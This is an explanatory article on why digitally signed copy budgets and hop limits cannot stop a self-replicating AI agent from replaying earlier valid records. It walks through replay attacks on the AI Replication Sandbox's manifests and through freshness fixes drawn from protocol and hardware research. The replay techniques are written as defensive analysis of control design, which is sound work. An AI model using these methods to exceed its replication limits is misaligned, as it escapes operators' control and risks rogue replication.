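# Why digital signatures on replication counters cannot stop replay of earlier signed copies

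## What is a signed replication counter, and how is an old one replayed?

A signed replication counter is a small piece of data, carried by a self-replicating AI agent, that is meant to limit the agent's copying. It holds a number, such as how many more copies of itself the agent may make, and a digital signature, which is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that no longer matches if anyone changes the data. The signature on an old counter remains valid, so an agent that kept a counter from when the number was higher can present that one instead. In computer security, presenting a previously valid message or record again is called replay.

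An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act on its own, for example by running commands or renting servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the application code and the software environment that both need. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines self-replication similarly in its RepliBench tests, which also cover whether the copy can make a further copy. Publicly available models have already replicated themselves in experiments, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

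An operator may have good reasons to let an agent copy itself, such as splitting a job or trying two strategies side by side, but the copying might not stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "rogue replication" for a population of copies that outlives its task and keeps running without authorisation, including instances that an organisation believes it has already shut down. This risk makes it appealing to have a limit that travels with the agent and applies to every copy.

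Besides the agent, such a scheme needs an issuer and a gate. The issuer holds the signing key and uses it to sign the agent's replication count or allowance. The signed data and the signature together form the agent's counter record. The gate checks this record before allowing a copy to run. It could be a compute provider or a service that releases the keys needed to decrypt the model's weights. One party can be both issuer and gate.

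*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for the legal registration of agents, describes a possible gate for a whole economy. Each new copy would need an entry in a register. Without one, the software that relays the parent agent's dealings would relay nothing for the copy, and banks, airlines and other companies would refuse to deal with it. The proposal concedes that an unregistered copy can be controlled only where somebody refuses it, or through action against the agent that created it. A copy that needs nothing from any gate escapes every limit described here, signed or not, so the examples below assume that each copy needs the gate.

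### Two kinds of limit, and why anyone would sign them

A copy budget is a counter of how many more copies an agent, or its whole lineage (the first agent and all its descendants), may make. A hop limit caps the number of generations between the first agent and any descendant. The first agent is generation 0, its copies are generation 1, and so on, so with a hop limit of 3, agents in generation 3 may not make copies.

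A hop limit bounds the number of generations, while a lineage budget bounds the total number of copies. If every agent makes five copies, a hop limit of 3 still permits 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 copies. A budget of 155 copies for the whole lineage gives the same total but allows a single chain 155 generations long. The budget is the better fit for a designer who wants to control the size of the population, and the hop limit is more useful if the worry is that agents drift further from human instructions with every generation. A designer can also use both.

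Proposals for AI agents already include signed hop limits for delegation, where one agent authorises another. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent that hands work to another agent issues it a certificate with a field for the maximum remaining depth. The value must be strictly lower than in the issuing agent's own certificate, so a chain that starts at depth *d* has at most *d* levels of agents. The scheme does not cover self-copying, but the arithmetic is the same.

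The counter record is signed because it sits among the agent's own files, and an agent that can run commands can edit its files. Without a signature, the agent could change "copies left: 0" to "copies left: 100", and the gate could not detect the change. With a signature, the edit fails because the agent does not have the issuer's key and so cannot compute a matching signature for the new number. Signing does not stop the agent from reading, deleting or duplicating the record, and duplication is what makes replay possible.

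### Three copies left

Suppose an issuer gives an agent a signed record that reads "3 copies left". The agent first saves a duplicate of the record. Each time it wants to copy itself, it presents a record to the gate. If the signature verifies and the number is above zero, the gate lets the copy run, and the issuer signs a new record with the number reduced by one. For simplicity, assume each copy starts with a record of 0 and makes no copies of its own.

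| Record presented | Signature | Gate's decision | New record | Copies made in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 left | valid | approve | 2 left | 1 |
| 2 left | valid | approve | 1 left | 2 |
| 1 left | valid | approve | 0 left | 3 |
| 0 left | valid | refuse | none | 3 |
| 3 left (the saved duplicate) | valid | approve | 2 left | 4 |
| 2 left | valid | approve | 1 left | 5 |
| 1 left | valid | approve | 0 left | 6 |

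The agent can then reuse the saved duplicate, because it can duplicate the file as often as it likes. After *n* replays it has made 3(*n* + 1) copies, which is 3 with no replay, 6 after one and 33 after ten. No number of replays leads to a refusal, so the budget limits how many copies the agent makes between replays, not the total.

The signature cannot stop this replay because the issuer did sign the replayed record, and nothing in it has changed. Checking a signature only exposes data that the issuer never signed, such as an altered record. The first and fifth lines of the table involve exactly the same bytes, so a gate that looks at the record alone must give the same answer both times. It either approves the replay or refuses the agent's legitimate first copy. A stronger signature algorithm or a longer key would not help, because the two records would still be identical.

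Like the gate, the issuer in the example cannot detect a replay, because it only checks the record it is given, subtracts one and signs the result. An issuer that kept its own tally of approved copies would catch the replay immediately, but then the tally would enforce the limit, and the signed record would do little more than document the approval.

An agent can also replay an old record without scheming, with the same result at the gate. If an operator restores the agent from last week's backup, its files will include last week's record, which it will present as current.

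The hop limit fails in the same way, but the agent does not need to save anything in advance, because copying an agent ordinarily means copying its files. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that survive by moving from machine to machine and pass their keys, policies and memory to each new instance. If the copied files include the first agent's record, every descendant has it.

If the hop limit is 3, the gate refuses copies to a generation 3 agent that presents its own record. But the agent can instead present the generation 0 record it inherited. The signature is valid and 0 is below 3, so the gate approves a copy with a generation 1 record, although the copy's true generation is 4. Its descendants can keep copying until their records reach generation 3, when their true generation is 6. One of them can then replay the same old record. With *r* replays along a single line of descent,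 the chain reaches generation 3(*r* + 1).

Naming the agent in the record would expose a grandchild that presents its ancestor's record, but only if the gate can distinguish the two agents. An agent normally proves its identity with a secret key, and if the key was copied along with everything else, the grandchild can give the same proof as its ancestor. The figure of 3(*n* + 1) copies is therefore a low estimate for the budget, because any copy that inherits both the saved record and the key can replay the record too.

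### A signed record in practice: the AI Replication Sandbox

The AI Replication Sandbox is a small open-source project for trying out controls on self-replicating agents. It is a simulation that runs entirely inside one Python program, where the "agents" are objects called workers and no real containers separate them, so it is poor evidence about how deployed systems behave. But its published code is a useful example of a signed counter record, because the record, the signature and the checks are all short enough to read in full.

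A component called the controller issues each worker a signed record called a manifest, which the worker must present to register before it can start. According to the Sandbox's *Security Model*, the signature covers the worker's identifier, its parent's identifier, its depth (the generation number, with 0 for the first worker), the time of issue, a snapshot of the worker's state, and its processor, memory and network permissions. The limits are in a separate policy, which the Sandbox's *Contract* page sets out. The `max_depth` limit is a hop limit: a worker at depth N can create children only if N + 1 is no greater than `max_depth`. The `max_replicas` limit caps the number of workers alive at the same time. It is not a copy budget in the sense used here, because each worker that shuts down makes room for another, so the total over time has no ceiling even if nobody cheats.

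The Sandbox signs manifests with HMAC, a hash-based message authentication code, in which the same secret key both creates and checks the code. The word "signature" more often refers to a public-key signature, in which a private key signs and a separate public key verifies, so that a party can check records without being able to make them. The Sandbox's *Threat Model & Limitations* page acknowledges that anyone with the HMAC key can forge manifests, and suggests public-key algorithms for settings where that matters. The choice between HMAC and public-key signatures makes no difference to replay. The code in the Sandbox's *Signer* joins the fields into one string *m*, computes HMAC(*K*, *m*) with the key *K*, and stores the result in the manifest. To verify the manifest, it repeats the computation and compares the results. This detects altered fields, and the documentation demonstrates it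 by changing the depth of a signed manifest from 0 to 5, which makes verification fail. An unaltered manifest still verifies next month or after the worker has shut down, provided the key stays the same, because the calculation doesn't depend on when the manifest is checked or whether it has been used before.

The threat-model page does not cover whether the Sandbox would accept a replayed manifest. It lists manifest tampering among the threats the project handles and has a separate list of out-of-scope threats, but replay appears on neither. This is a little surprising, since the page assumes agents that may try to exceed their replication budget. The closest it comes is a remark about signing: "Once a manifest is signed, it cannot be revoked." The controller can only deregister the worker.

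In the Sandbox's *Controller*, the registration function verifies the signature, checks that a worker without a parent has depth 0, checks that the depth does not exceed `max_depth`, and evaluates any user-added stop conditions. It then enters the worker in a registry of live workers. It keeps no list of used manifests, and although the signed fields include the time of issue, the function never compares it with the clock. When a worker shuts down, the controller deletes its registry entry. The controller then cannot distinguish the old manifest from a new one, so registering it again would succeed unless a user-added stop condition happened to catch it. This is inferred from the code, not tested, but the function is short and leaves little room for another reading.

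Replaying an old manifest also bypasses other protections, including the cap on live workers and the minimum waiting time between copies, because the controller applies them when it issues a manifest, not when a worker presents one. The lifetime limit does not prevent replay either. In the Sandbox's *Worker* code, the expiry time runs from the moment the worker starts, so a worker that returns with an old manifest gets a full new lifetime. The emergency kill switch is more effective. Registration does not check it, but every worker checks it before each task and shuts down if somebody has engaged it.

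The code guards against workers making false claims about their depth. When a worker asks for a child, the controller looks up the parent's depth in its registry and adds one. According to a comment in the code, this prevents "depth spoofing", where a caller claims depth 0 while being several levels down. But the depth in the registry comes from the manifest that the worker presented when it registered. If the first worker has shut down and someone presents its manifest again, the registry will again contain a worker at depth 0, and that worker may start a new chain of full length. A worker at the depth limit could get hold of such a manifest, since all workers share the same memory. In so open a simulation, a misbehaving worker would have easier ways round the rules than replay, and the threat-model page acknowledges that the simulated containers can be bypassed. Moving the workers to properly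 isolated machines would close those easier routes but would not prevent replay.

*Replication* (2026) specifies a design that does not give the agent a counter at all. It covers Bardo, a system of autonomous agents that trade with real money, and shows what the designers intend rather than how a running system performs. An agent there can create copies, called Replicants, to test a trading idea and report back. Each Replicant has a fixed lifetime, by default 1,440 ticks of 60 seconds, or about 24 hours, which nobody can extend after the copy starts. Replicants may not create further copies, which amounts to a hop limit of 1, and a parent may have at most five of them running at once. The specification assigns the lifetime and the ban on further copying to the layer that provides the computing power, and the cap of five to a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Because the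 timer that ends a Replicant's life runs on the provider's side, a Replicant that saved all its files would still have no earlier allowance to present.

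## What exactly does a valid signature prove?

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, describe in roughly this form:

1. Key generation takes a security parameter *k*, which governs how strong the scheme is, and produces a public key *PK* and a matching secret key *SK*.
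2. Signing takes a message *m* and the secret key *SK*, and produces a signature *s*.
3. Verification takes *s*, *m* and *PK*, and returns "true" if *s* is a valid signature for *m* and "false" if not.

In a replication scheme, the issuer runs the first two algorithms and the gate runs the third. The message is the content of the counter record.

Goldwasser and her colleagues complained that people called signature schemes secure without specifying the attack, so they ranked the possible attacks and the ways to break a scheme. The definition that became standard requires a scheme to resist even the weakest kind of break under the strongest attack. That attack is the adaptive chosen-message attack, in which the attacker can have the real signer sign any messages it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. Goldwasser's paper compares the signer to a notary who has to sign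 more or less arbitrary documents on demand. The weakest break is existential forgery, which means producing a valid signature on at least one new message, even a meaningless one that the attacker did not pick.

A scheme that withstands even this combination is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack. Written as a game, the definition has four steps:

1. The signer generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
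2. The attacker submits a message and receives its signature, and may repeat this as often as its running time allows.
3. The attacker outputs a message *m*\* and a signature *s*\*.
4. The attacker wins if *s*\* is valid for *m*\* and *m*\* is not one of the messages it submitted in step 2.

The scheme is secure if every attacker that runs in time polynomial in *k* has a negligible chance of winning, meaning a chance that is below 1/*p*(*k*) for every polynomial *p* once *k* is large enough.

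The second condition in step 4 excludes replay. Without it, every attacker would win by handing back a signature it had just received. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that forging means producing a new signature, and that presenting one obtained from the real signer is not forgery, "any more than passing around an authentic handwritten signature is an instance of forgery". In the example of the agent with three copies left, the issuer signed "3 left", "2 left", "1 left" and "0 left", so all four messages are on the list from step 2. The agent would win the game by producing a valid record reading "100 left", but not by presenting "3 left" a second time, so no proof that the scheme is secure covers this replay.

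A stricter definition of forgery would not change this. In the 1988 scheme, one message can have many valid signatures, so a stricter definition could also count a new signature on an old message as a forgery. A replayed record would still not count as one, because both its message and its signature are old.

### Why the answer never changes

Signing a newer record doesn't change any of the three inputs used to verify the old one. The verification algorithm in the 1988 scheme uses no randomness, so it must return "true" for the old record again. In the first version of that scheme, the signing algorithm takes the number of previously signed messages as an extra input, but the verification algorithm has no input for how many messages the signer has signed by now.

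An issuer could make old records fail verification by changing its key pair with every new record, but the gate would then have to obtain and store the newest public key for each agent. That amounts to keeping the latest counter value outside the agent, using a key in place of the number.

For most purposes, lasting validity is an advantage. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, give the example of somebody who keeps a superior's signed instructions as evidence that he acted properly. They also want the server to keep old public keys, so that an arbiter can still check old signatures after the signer has changed keys. The signed instructions would be useless as evidence if their signature lapsed whenever the superior signed something newer.

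Raising the security parameter *k* does not prevent replay either. It lowers an attacker's chance of forging a signature, but a replayed record verifies with probability 1 for every *k*, because a working scheme has to accept the signatures its own signer made. Changing the algorithm does not prevent replay either. Goldwasser and her colleagues based their scheme on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while Cramer and Damgård (1994), in *Secure Signature Schemes based on Interactive Protocols*, showed how to build practical schemes on other hard problems, such as the discrete logarithm problem. All of these schemes are designed to meet the same definition of security, which does not cover replay.

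### Four claims a gate might want to check

Before allowing a copy, a gate might check that the record came from the issuer, that nobody altered it, that it belongs to the agent presenting it, and that it is the latest.

A valid signature is evidence that the record came from the issuer, provided that the issuer has not leaked its secret key and the gate has the right public key. Needham and Schroeder warn that an intruder who could plant a false public key for their server could impersonate the server. The issuer must also avoid signing anything else that a gate could mistake for a counter record. If it also signed storage allowances as "3 left" with the same key, an agent could present one as a replication counter. Abadi and Needham (1994), in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, therefore recommend that the meaning of a message depend only on its content.

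The signature also shows that nobody altered or recombined the fields it covers, provided that the issuer signed them together. If the issuer signed the agent's name and the number separately, an agent with two records could combine the name from one with the number from the other.

It is harder to establish that the record belongs to this agent. The signed part must name the agent, as an attack described by Abadi and Needham shows. In a key-exchange protocol by Denning and Sacco, a party A signs a new conversation key and a timestamp, then encrypts the result and sends it to B. The signed part names neither party, so B can decrypt the message, re-encrypt the signed part for a third party C, and impersonate A until the timestamp is too old. C receives a genuine, recent signature on unaltered data. Abadi and Needham fix this by including both names in the signed part. A counter record also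 needs the agent's name, but the name is not enough, because a copied agent may hold the same identity key.

A signature cannot support the fourth claim, that a record is the latest, under any conditions on the keys or fields. A record is the latest only if the issuer has signed none since, and this can change while the record's bytes stay the same. Writing "this is the latest record" into the record would not help, because the signature would still verify after a newer record had made the statement false.

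In computer security, data is authentic if it came from the right source unaltered, and fresh if it is also current. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al., 2025) describes "authentic yet stale" data that an attacker who controls a cloud application's storage can feed back to the application. The protections the paper reviews use separate steps to verify the signature on saved data and to check that the data is current.

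Commercial hardware often provides authenticity without freshness. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) compares eight commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs), processor features that isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Six of the eight protect the integrity of data in memory, but only one of them, an early version of Intel's SGX, also protects its freshness. In the later server version of SGX, an attacker with access to the memory can replace a value and its authentication code with an older pair, and the processor will not detect the change. The early version was limited to 128–256 MB of protected memory because its freshness checks and other overheads made it slow, while the server version scales to 512 GB. The comparison introduces the paper's own design, which offers both properties, and it concerns memory chips rather than AI agents. Still,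 it shows that engineers can keep integrity while leaving out freshness, and that they have done so to gain speed and memory capacity.

### How protocol designers came to treat freshness separately

Needham and Schroeder's 1978 paper already assumed an intruder who could copy, alter and replay any message on the network. Its best-known protocol lets two parties, A and B, obtain a shared secret key for one conversation. Each already shares a long-term key with a trusted server. The protocol uses these shared keys instead of signatures, but they serve a similar purpose, since a message encrypted with a key that only B and the server know must have come from the server if B did not write it. The protocol has five messages:

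1. A sends the server both names and a nonce, a value that A uses only once.
2. The server replies to A, under A's long-term key, with the nonce, B's name, a new conversation key, and a sealed packet for B. The packet contains the conversation key and A's name, encrypted under B's long-term key.
3. A forwards the packet to B.
4. B sends A a nonce of its own, encrypted with the conversation key.
5. A returns B's nonce minus one, encrypted with the same key.

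A knows that the server's reply is new because it contains A's nonce, but B cannot tell whether the packet is new. Needham and Schroeder saw part of this problem. They recognized that B cannot be sure the third message is not a replay unless B remembers indefinitely which keys A has used, and they added the last two messages as a remedy.

*Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) addressed a gap in this remedy. Suppose an intruder has recorded an old packet and has since learned the conversation key inside it. The intruder sends the packet to B, who decrypts it and replies with a nonce. The intruder uses the old key to answer correctly, and B takes the intruder for A. According to a later note by Schroeder, Gifford and Needham, *Authentication Revisited*, the intruder could keep up this pretence indefinitely.

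The last two messages show that somebody who knows the conversation key is present now, but not that the key is new. Abadi and Needham turned this into the design principle that recent use of a key is no evidence of its age, and found the same error in a later protocol for delegation between computers. Similarly, if the gate challenges a replicating agent to prove its identity, a correct answer shows that an agent with the right key is present now, but the counter record it hands over can still be old.

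Replaying a counter record is easier than the attack on Needham and Schroeder's protocol. The intruder in that attack had to record a packet and learn an old conversation key, whereas an agent needs only a file the issuer gave it.

Denning and Sacco's remedy was a timestamp. According to the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* page, the server puts the time into both its reply to A and the sealed packet for B. B can then compare the timestamp with its own clock and reject an old packet. This also removes the need for the last two of the protocol's five messages. Needham and Schroeder later published another solution, in which B first contributes a nonce that the server includes in the packet. Both remedies let B check the packet against something it already has, either its clock or a nonce it remembers.

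### A logic that separates "once said" from "believes"

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, made the distinction formal. Their logic tracks what each party in a protocol is entitled to conclude from the messages it receives. "Believes" is a technical term here: a party that believes a statement may act as though it were true. "Said" means that a party sent the statement at some time, perhaps long ago. A statement is "fresh" if nobody has sent it in any message before the current run of the protocol. Three of the rules matter for a signed record:

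- **Message meaning.** If P believes that *K* is Q's public key, and P sees *X* signed with the matching secret key, then P believes that Q said *X*.
- **Nonce verification.** If P believes that *X* is fresh and that Q said *X*, then P believes that Q believes *X*.
- **Jurisdiction.** If P believes that Q is an authority on *X* and that Q believes *X*, then P believes *X*.

Let P be the gate, Q the issuer, and *X* the statement "this agent has 3 copies left". The first rule lets the gate conclude from the signature that the issuer said *X*. Because the gate accepts the issuer as an authority on copy counts, the third rule would let it act on *X* if it knew that the issuer still believed *X*. Only the second rule lets the gate infer that the issuer believes *X* from the fact that the issuer said it, and that rule requires *X* to be fresh, which nothing in the record establishes. Burrows and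 his colleagues observe that when a party has merely decrypted a message, "we have no idea whether it is new or the result of a replay".

Burrows and colleagues find the same gap in Needham and Schroeder's protocol. They can complete the proof for B only by assuming that the conversation key is fresh. They call this assumption dubious, and the protocol's designers had not realised they were making it. A gate that approves a copy because its signature verifies similarly relies on the assumption that the counter record is fresh.

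The logic covers only honest parties, and an agent that replays records is not honest. The logic still applies here because it is used to derive what the gate can conclude about a statement by the issuer, and the agent only carries the message between them.

The 1990 journal version of *A Logic of Authentication* gives a closer parallel to the counter record because it involves public-key signatures. Burrows and his colleagues examined a draft of X.509, an international standard that included protocols for signed communication. In the three-message protocol, A signs and timestamps the first message, but the draft suggested that B need not check the timestamp. Without that check, B can conclude only that A once said the contents. An intruder can send B an old signed message from A and receive B's new nonce in reply. The intruder then gets A to start a separate conversation, passes B's nonce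 to A as its own, and forwards A's signed answer to B. B now has two genuine signatures from A and wrongly concludes that it is talking to A, even though the intruder has not learned a secret key or forged a signature.

A counter record needs a stricter test than these protocols do, because "fresh" in the logic does not mean "latest". A record that the issuer signed a month ago and has not replaced is the latest but not fresh. A record signed a minute ago would pass a timestamp check even if the issuer had replaced it thirty seconds later. The difference matters little for conversation keys, because a recent key does not become wrong when the server issues another. But each new counter record makes the previous one false, so the gate has to check whether the issuer has signed a newer one.

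## Could anything else stored inside the agent reveal that a record is old?

The simplest way to help the gate recognize an old record would be to store something extra with the agent, such as a serial number, a log of earlier records or a secret key. Designers already use most of these for other purposes, but they all fail against replay for the same reason, which a short argument can show precisely.

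### The restoration argument

Let *S* be the counter record and everything else stored with the agent that the gate's check depends on, such as keys, logs or programs. The gate may also draw new random bits *R* for each check, for instance to send the agent a nonce. The check is then a function *C*(*S*, *R*) that returns "accept" or "reject".

1. At the start, the agent may make copies and its state is *S*₁. Let *p* be the probability that *C*(*S*₁, *R*) accepts. A usable scheme needs *p* close to 1, or it will refuse legitimate copies.
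2. The agent saves *S*₁, makes its copies and ends in state *S*₂, which contains the record "0 left". The gate rejects *S*₂, as it should.
3. The agent puts *S*₁ back and asks again. The gate draws new random bits *R*′.
4. *R*′ has the same distribution as *R* and does not depend on anything the agent did in between, so *C*(*S*₁, *R*′) accepts with probability *p*, exactly as before.

The gate's chance of catching the replay is therefore 1 − *p*, which is also its chance of wrongly refusing the agent's first copy. A gate that caught 99% of replays would also refuse 99% of legitimate first copies. To do better, the check needs another input that has changed since step 1 and that the agent cannot change back.

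A longer conversation with the agent does not help the gate detect an old record. The gate's first challenge depends only on its random bits. The agent's answer depends on the challenge, the restored state and perhaps some random bits of its own, and the gate's next challenge depends on the messages so far. So each message and the gate's final decision have the same distributions as in the original conversation.

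The argument assumes that the agent restores everything the check reads. If it restores the old record but overlooks a log file that the check also reads, the gate may detect the mismatch. The agent does not have to restore anything else, so it can keep its memory of having made three copies and any plans for making more.

The argument also assumes that the gate has no memory of its own, such as a list of the records it has seen, and no clock, because time is an input that the agent cannot turn back. Any check that catches replay must violate one of these assumptions, so a designer can look for a remedy there.

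There is a close parallel in computer security. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that run inside TEEs and save their state to an ordinary disk for crash recovery. In its example, a program starts in state *s*₀, and each input moves it to a new state: *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁), then *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *i*₂). An attacker who controls the operating system stops the program after it has saved *s*₁ and restarts it with *s*₀. The next input then takes it to *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂), as if *i*₁ had never arrived. If *s*₀ were "3 left" and each input were a request for a copy, the program would have approved two copies but counted only one.

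New random bits do not prevent this. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes the same attack on a program that has a secure random number generator. Neither paper is about AI agents, but the argument does not depend on what kind of program is restored.

### Sequence numbers, dates and hash chains

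Suppose the issuer numbers its records, so that "3 left" is number 1 and "0 left" is number 4. Anyone who sees two records can tell which is newer, even if the issuer later renews the budget and signs a second record reading "3 left". But the gate receives only the record the agent presents. To refuse number 1, the gate would need evidence that number 4 exists, which the agent will not provide.

Without a clock, the gate can use a record's date of issue only as a sequence number, to put records in order. Even with a clock, it can work out how old a record is but not whether a newer one exists. The clock also has to be outside the agent's control, because otherwise the agent could set it back when restoring an old record.

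Hash chains are more elaborate. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and it should be infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before:

- *r*₀ = (3 left)
- *r*₁ = (2 left, *H*(*r*₀))
- *r*₂ = (1 left, *H*(*r*₁))
- *r*₃ = (0 left, *H*(*r*₂))

The agent must now present its whole chain, and the gate recomputes the hashes. If the agent leaves out *r*₁ or swaps two records, the hashes no longer match. A hash chain therefore lets the gate check that the records presented are in order and that none is missing between them.

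The chain does not show whether records are missing from its end. An agent that wants to replay "3 left" presents *r*₀ alone, which is the chain it had before its first copy. Nothing in *r*₀ points forward to *r*₁, because the issuer signed *r*₀ before *r*₁ existed. Cutting records off the end of a valid chain always leaves a valid chain. The gate could detect the cut only if it got the newest hash from somewhere other than the agent.

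A hash chain can still provide evidence of a replay afterwards. When the agent replays *r*₀, the issuer signs a second successor to it. If each record includes something that varies, such as its time of issue, the two successors differ, and anyone who sees both can tell that the agent used *r*₀ twice.

Brandenburger and colleagues describe protocols that use this kind of evidence to protect several clients of one untrusted server. Each client keeps a little data about the history it has seen. If the server shows two clients different histories, it must keep those histories separate from then on, or one of the clients will detect the attack. This property, called fork-linearizability, depends on the clients' memory. The clients can also detect the attack by comparing their histories over a separate channel. The equivalent for replicating agents would be a group of gates that store the hashes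 they have seen and compare them, but this drops the assumption that the gate has no memory.

### Encryption and keys held by the agent

If the issuer encrypted each record so that only the gate could read it, the agent could still replay an old one, because it can present a file without reading it. The agent couldn't read its allowance to find the most generous record, but it could present the file it received first, or try them all if it had lost track.

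When TEEs save data, they encrypt it and add an authentication check, a process called sealing. The processor derives the sealing key from its own secret and the program's identity, so the operating system can neither read the saved data nor alter it unnoticed. But Wilde and colleagues point out that a program loading sealed data cannot tell whether it is the latest version. Encryption schemes usually mix in random bits, so encrypting the same record twice gives different results. This hides that the records are the same, but the older result still decrypts correctly.

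If the agent carries a private key that matches a public key named in the record, somebody who has stolen only the record cannot use it. The key cannot reveal that a record is old, however, because the agent can prove its identity whether its record is old or new.

The issuer cannot reliably prevent this by requiring a new key pair for every record. With new keys, an old record would fail if the agent answered with its current key, but an agent that saved the old record could also have saved the matching private key. In the restoration argument, the key is part of *S*.

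A key that never leaves a chip would be harder to save. It could tie the record to one machine, so that a copy of the agent elsewhere could not use the record. But if the key stays the same while the records change, the agent on the original machine can still use the key with an old record. A hardware key also doesn't necessarily identify one particular agent. Wilde and colleagues note that two instances of the same program on the same machine have access to the same sealing key, and that TEEs offer no support for telling them apart.

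### A rule to delete old records

The issuer could require the agent to delete each record when the next one arrives. An agent that complies cannot present an old record by mistake, and an intruder who breaks in later will find only the current one. The rule does not help if an operator restores a backup made before the deletion.

A dishonest agent can break the rule by keeping a copy of the record, and the gate cannot detect this by asking for proof of deletion. Suppose one agent deletes its only copy, while another hides a duplicate on a rented server before deleting the original. The second agent can still compute and send every message the first can, so the gate will accept any proof from the second that it would accept from the first.

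Somebody else could enforce the deletion, but they would have to control every place the agent can store data, including machines the gate has no record of. Storing one number for each agent would be much easier.

### Code that keeps its own count

A more ambitious design gives the agent a program instead of a record. The program contains a signing key and a counter set to 3. Each time the agent asks, the program signs an approval for the gate and lowers the counter. It stops when the counter reaches 0. To keep the agent from extracting the key or editing the counter, the designer obfuscates the program, which means transforming it to hide its inner workings without changing its behavior.

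Even if the obfuscation worked perfectly, the agent could copy the program file before running it, because copying doesn't require understanding the code. After three approvals, it would start the copy, whose counter would still be at 3.

Keeping the counter in the program's working memory instead of its file does not help. Brandenburger and colleagues consider a similar idea for TEEs, where an attacker can neither read nor change a protected program's working memory. The program could keep a hash of its latest state there and compare it with whatever it loads from disk. But the hash disappears when the program stops, and the attacker can stop the program at any time. The input that the agent cannot change back must therefore also survive a restart.

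Cryptographers reached the same conclusion when they asked how to make a program that runs only once. In *One-Time Programs*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) defined a one-time program for a function *f* as one that lets the user compute *f*(*x*) for a single input *x* of their choice and learn nothing else about *f*. A *k*-time program allows *k* inputs, much like a copy budget of *k*. The three observed that software alone can never enforce such a limit, because the user can copy the program and run it again on another input, and that obfuscated programs can be run any number of times.

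Their solution adds a very simple piece of hardware, the one-time memory. Each device holds two secret keys, *k*₀ and *k*₁, and one tamper-proof bit that starts at 0. It works as follows:

1. The user sends the device a bit *b*, either 0 or 1.
2. The device checks that its tamper-proof bit is still 0. If not, it returns an error.
3. The device sets the tamper-proof bit to 1 and returns *k*₀ or *k*₁, according to *b*. It never reads the other key.

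The rest of the one-time program can be ordinary software that the user can copy freely. The construction builds on garbled circuits, Andrew Yao's technique for scrambling a program so that running it takes one key for each bit of the input. The one-time memories supply these keys. Once the user has chosen an input, they cannot get the keys for any bit that differs in another input, so copying the software does not let them run it on a different input. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed that this can turn any standard program into a one-time program if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The device must also keep the unread key secret and protect its single bit from tampering. That bit is the input that the restoration argument requires, because it changes from 0 to 1 and the user cannot change it back.

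The approval that a one-time program produces is ordinary data, so a replicating agent could save it and present it to the gate twice. To prevent this, the gate would need to send a nonce for the program to sign, so that each approval is valid for only one request. A *k*-time program could then produce at most *k* approvals, no matter how often the agent restored its files.

One-time memories are simple in theory, but they are not sold. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post about a later attempt to build one-time programs, gives this as the likely reason nobody uses such programs. The project tried instead to use the secure hardware already found in phones and cloud services.

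### The quantum exception

Ordinary digital data can always be copied, but no procedure can duplicate an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem). If part of the agent's state were quantum, the agent might be unable to save it in step 2 of the restoration argument.

This is not enough to make every program single-use. Broadbent and Gutoski (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, proved that general one-time programs cannot be built from quantum information alone, even under computational assumptions. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC₀ Adversaries* (2025) explains why for programs whose output depends only on the input. The user runs the program on *x* and reads the output. Because the output was certain, reading it hardly disturbs the quantum state. The user then runs the same steps backwards, which recovers the original state without copying it,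 and runs the program on another input. This takes nearly noise-free quantum hardware, but a security proof cannot assume that the attacker lacks it.

Programs with random outputs can sometimes resist this attack, because reading an unpredictable result changes the state irreversibly. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) looks for definitions under which such programs can be single-use. Signing is a promising case because one message can have many valid signatures.

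Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry proposed one-shot signatures on this basis in 2020. The signer creates an ordinary public key together with a quantum signing key that can sign only one message. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) describes how this works for a one-bit message. The signing key is a quantum superposition of many strings that all match the public key, and each string is a valid signature on its own first bit. To sign, the signer steers the superposition towards strings that begin with the message bit and then measures it, which produces one of those strings at random and destroys the rest. The scheme is secure if even a signer who created both keys has only a negligible chance of producing valid signatures on two different messages.

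To enforce a copy budget with one-shot signatures, the issuer could sign a record that lists three one-shot public keys. For each copy, the agent would have to sign the gate's nonce with one of the matching quantum keys. The agent could still replay the record, but a used key could not sign a new nonce, so the gate would not need to remember which keys the agent had used. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026), enforcing single use without quantum keys requires something external, such as a shared ledger or a trusted bulletin board. However, quantum signing keys could not be restored from a backup, so an honest agent that lost one in a crash would lose that part of its allowance.

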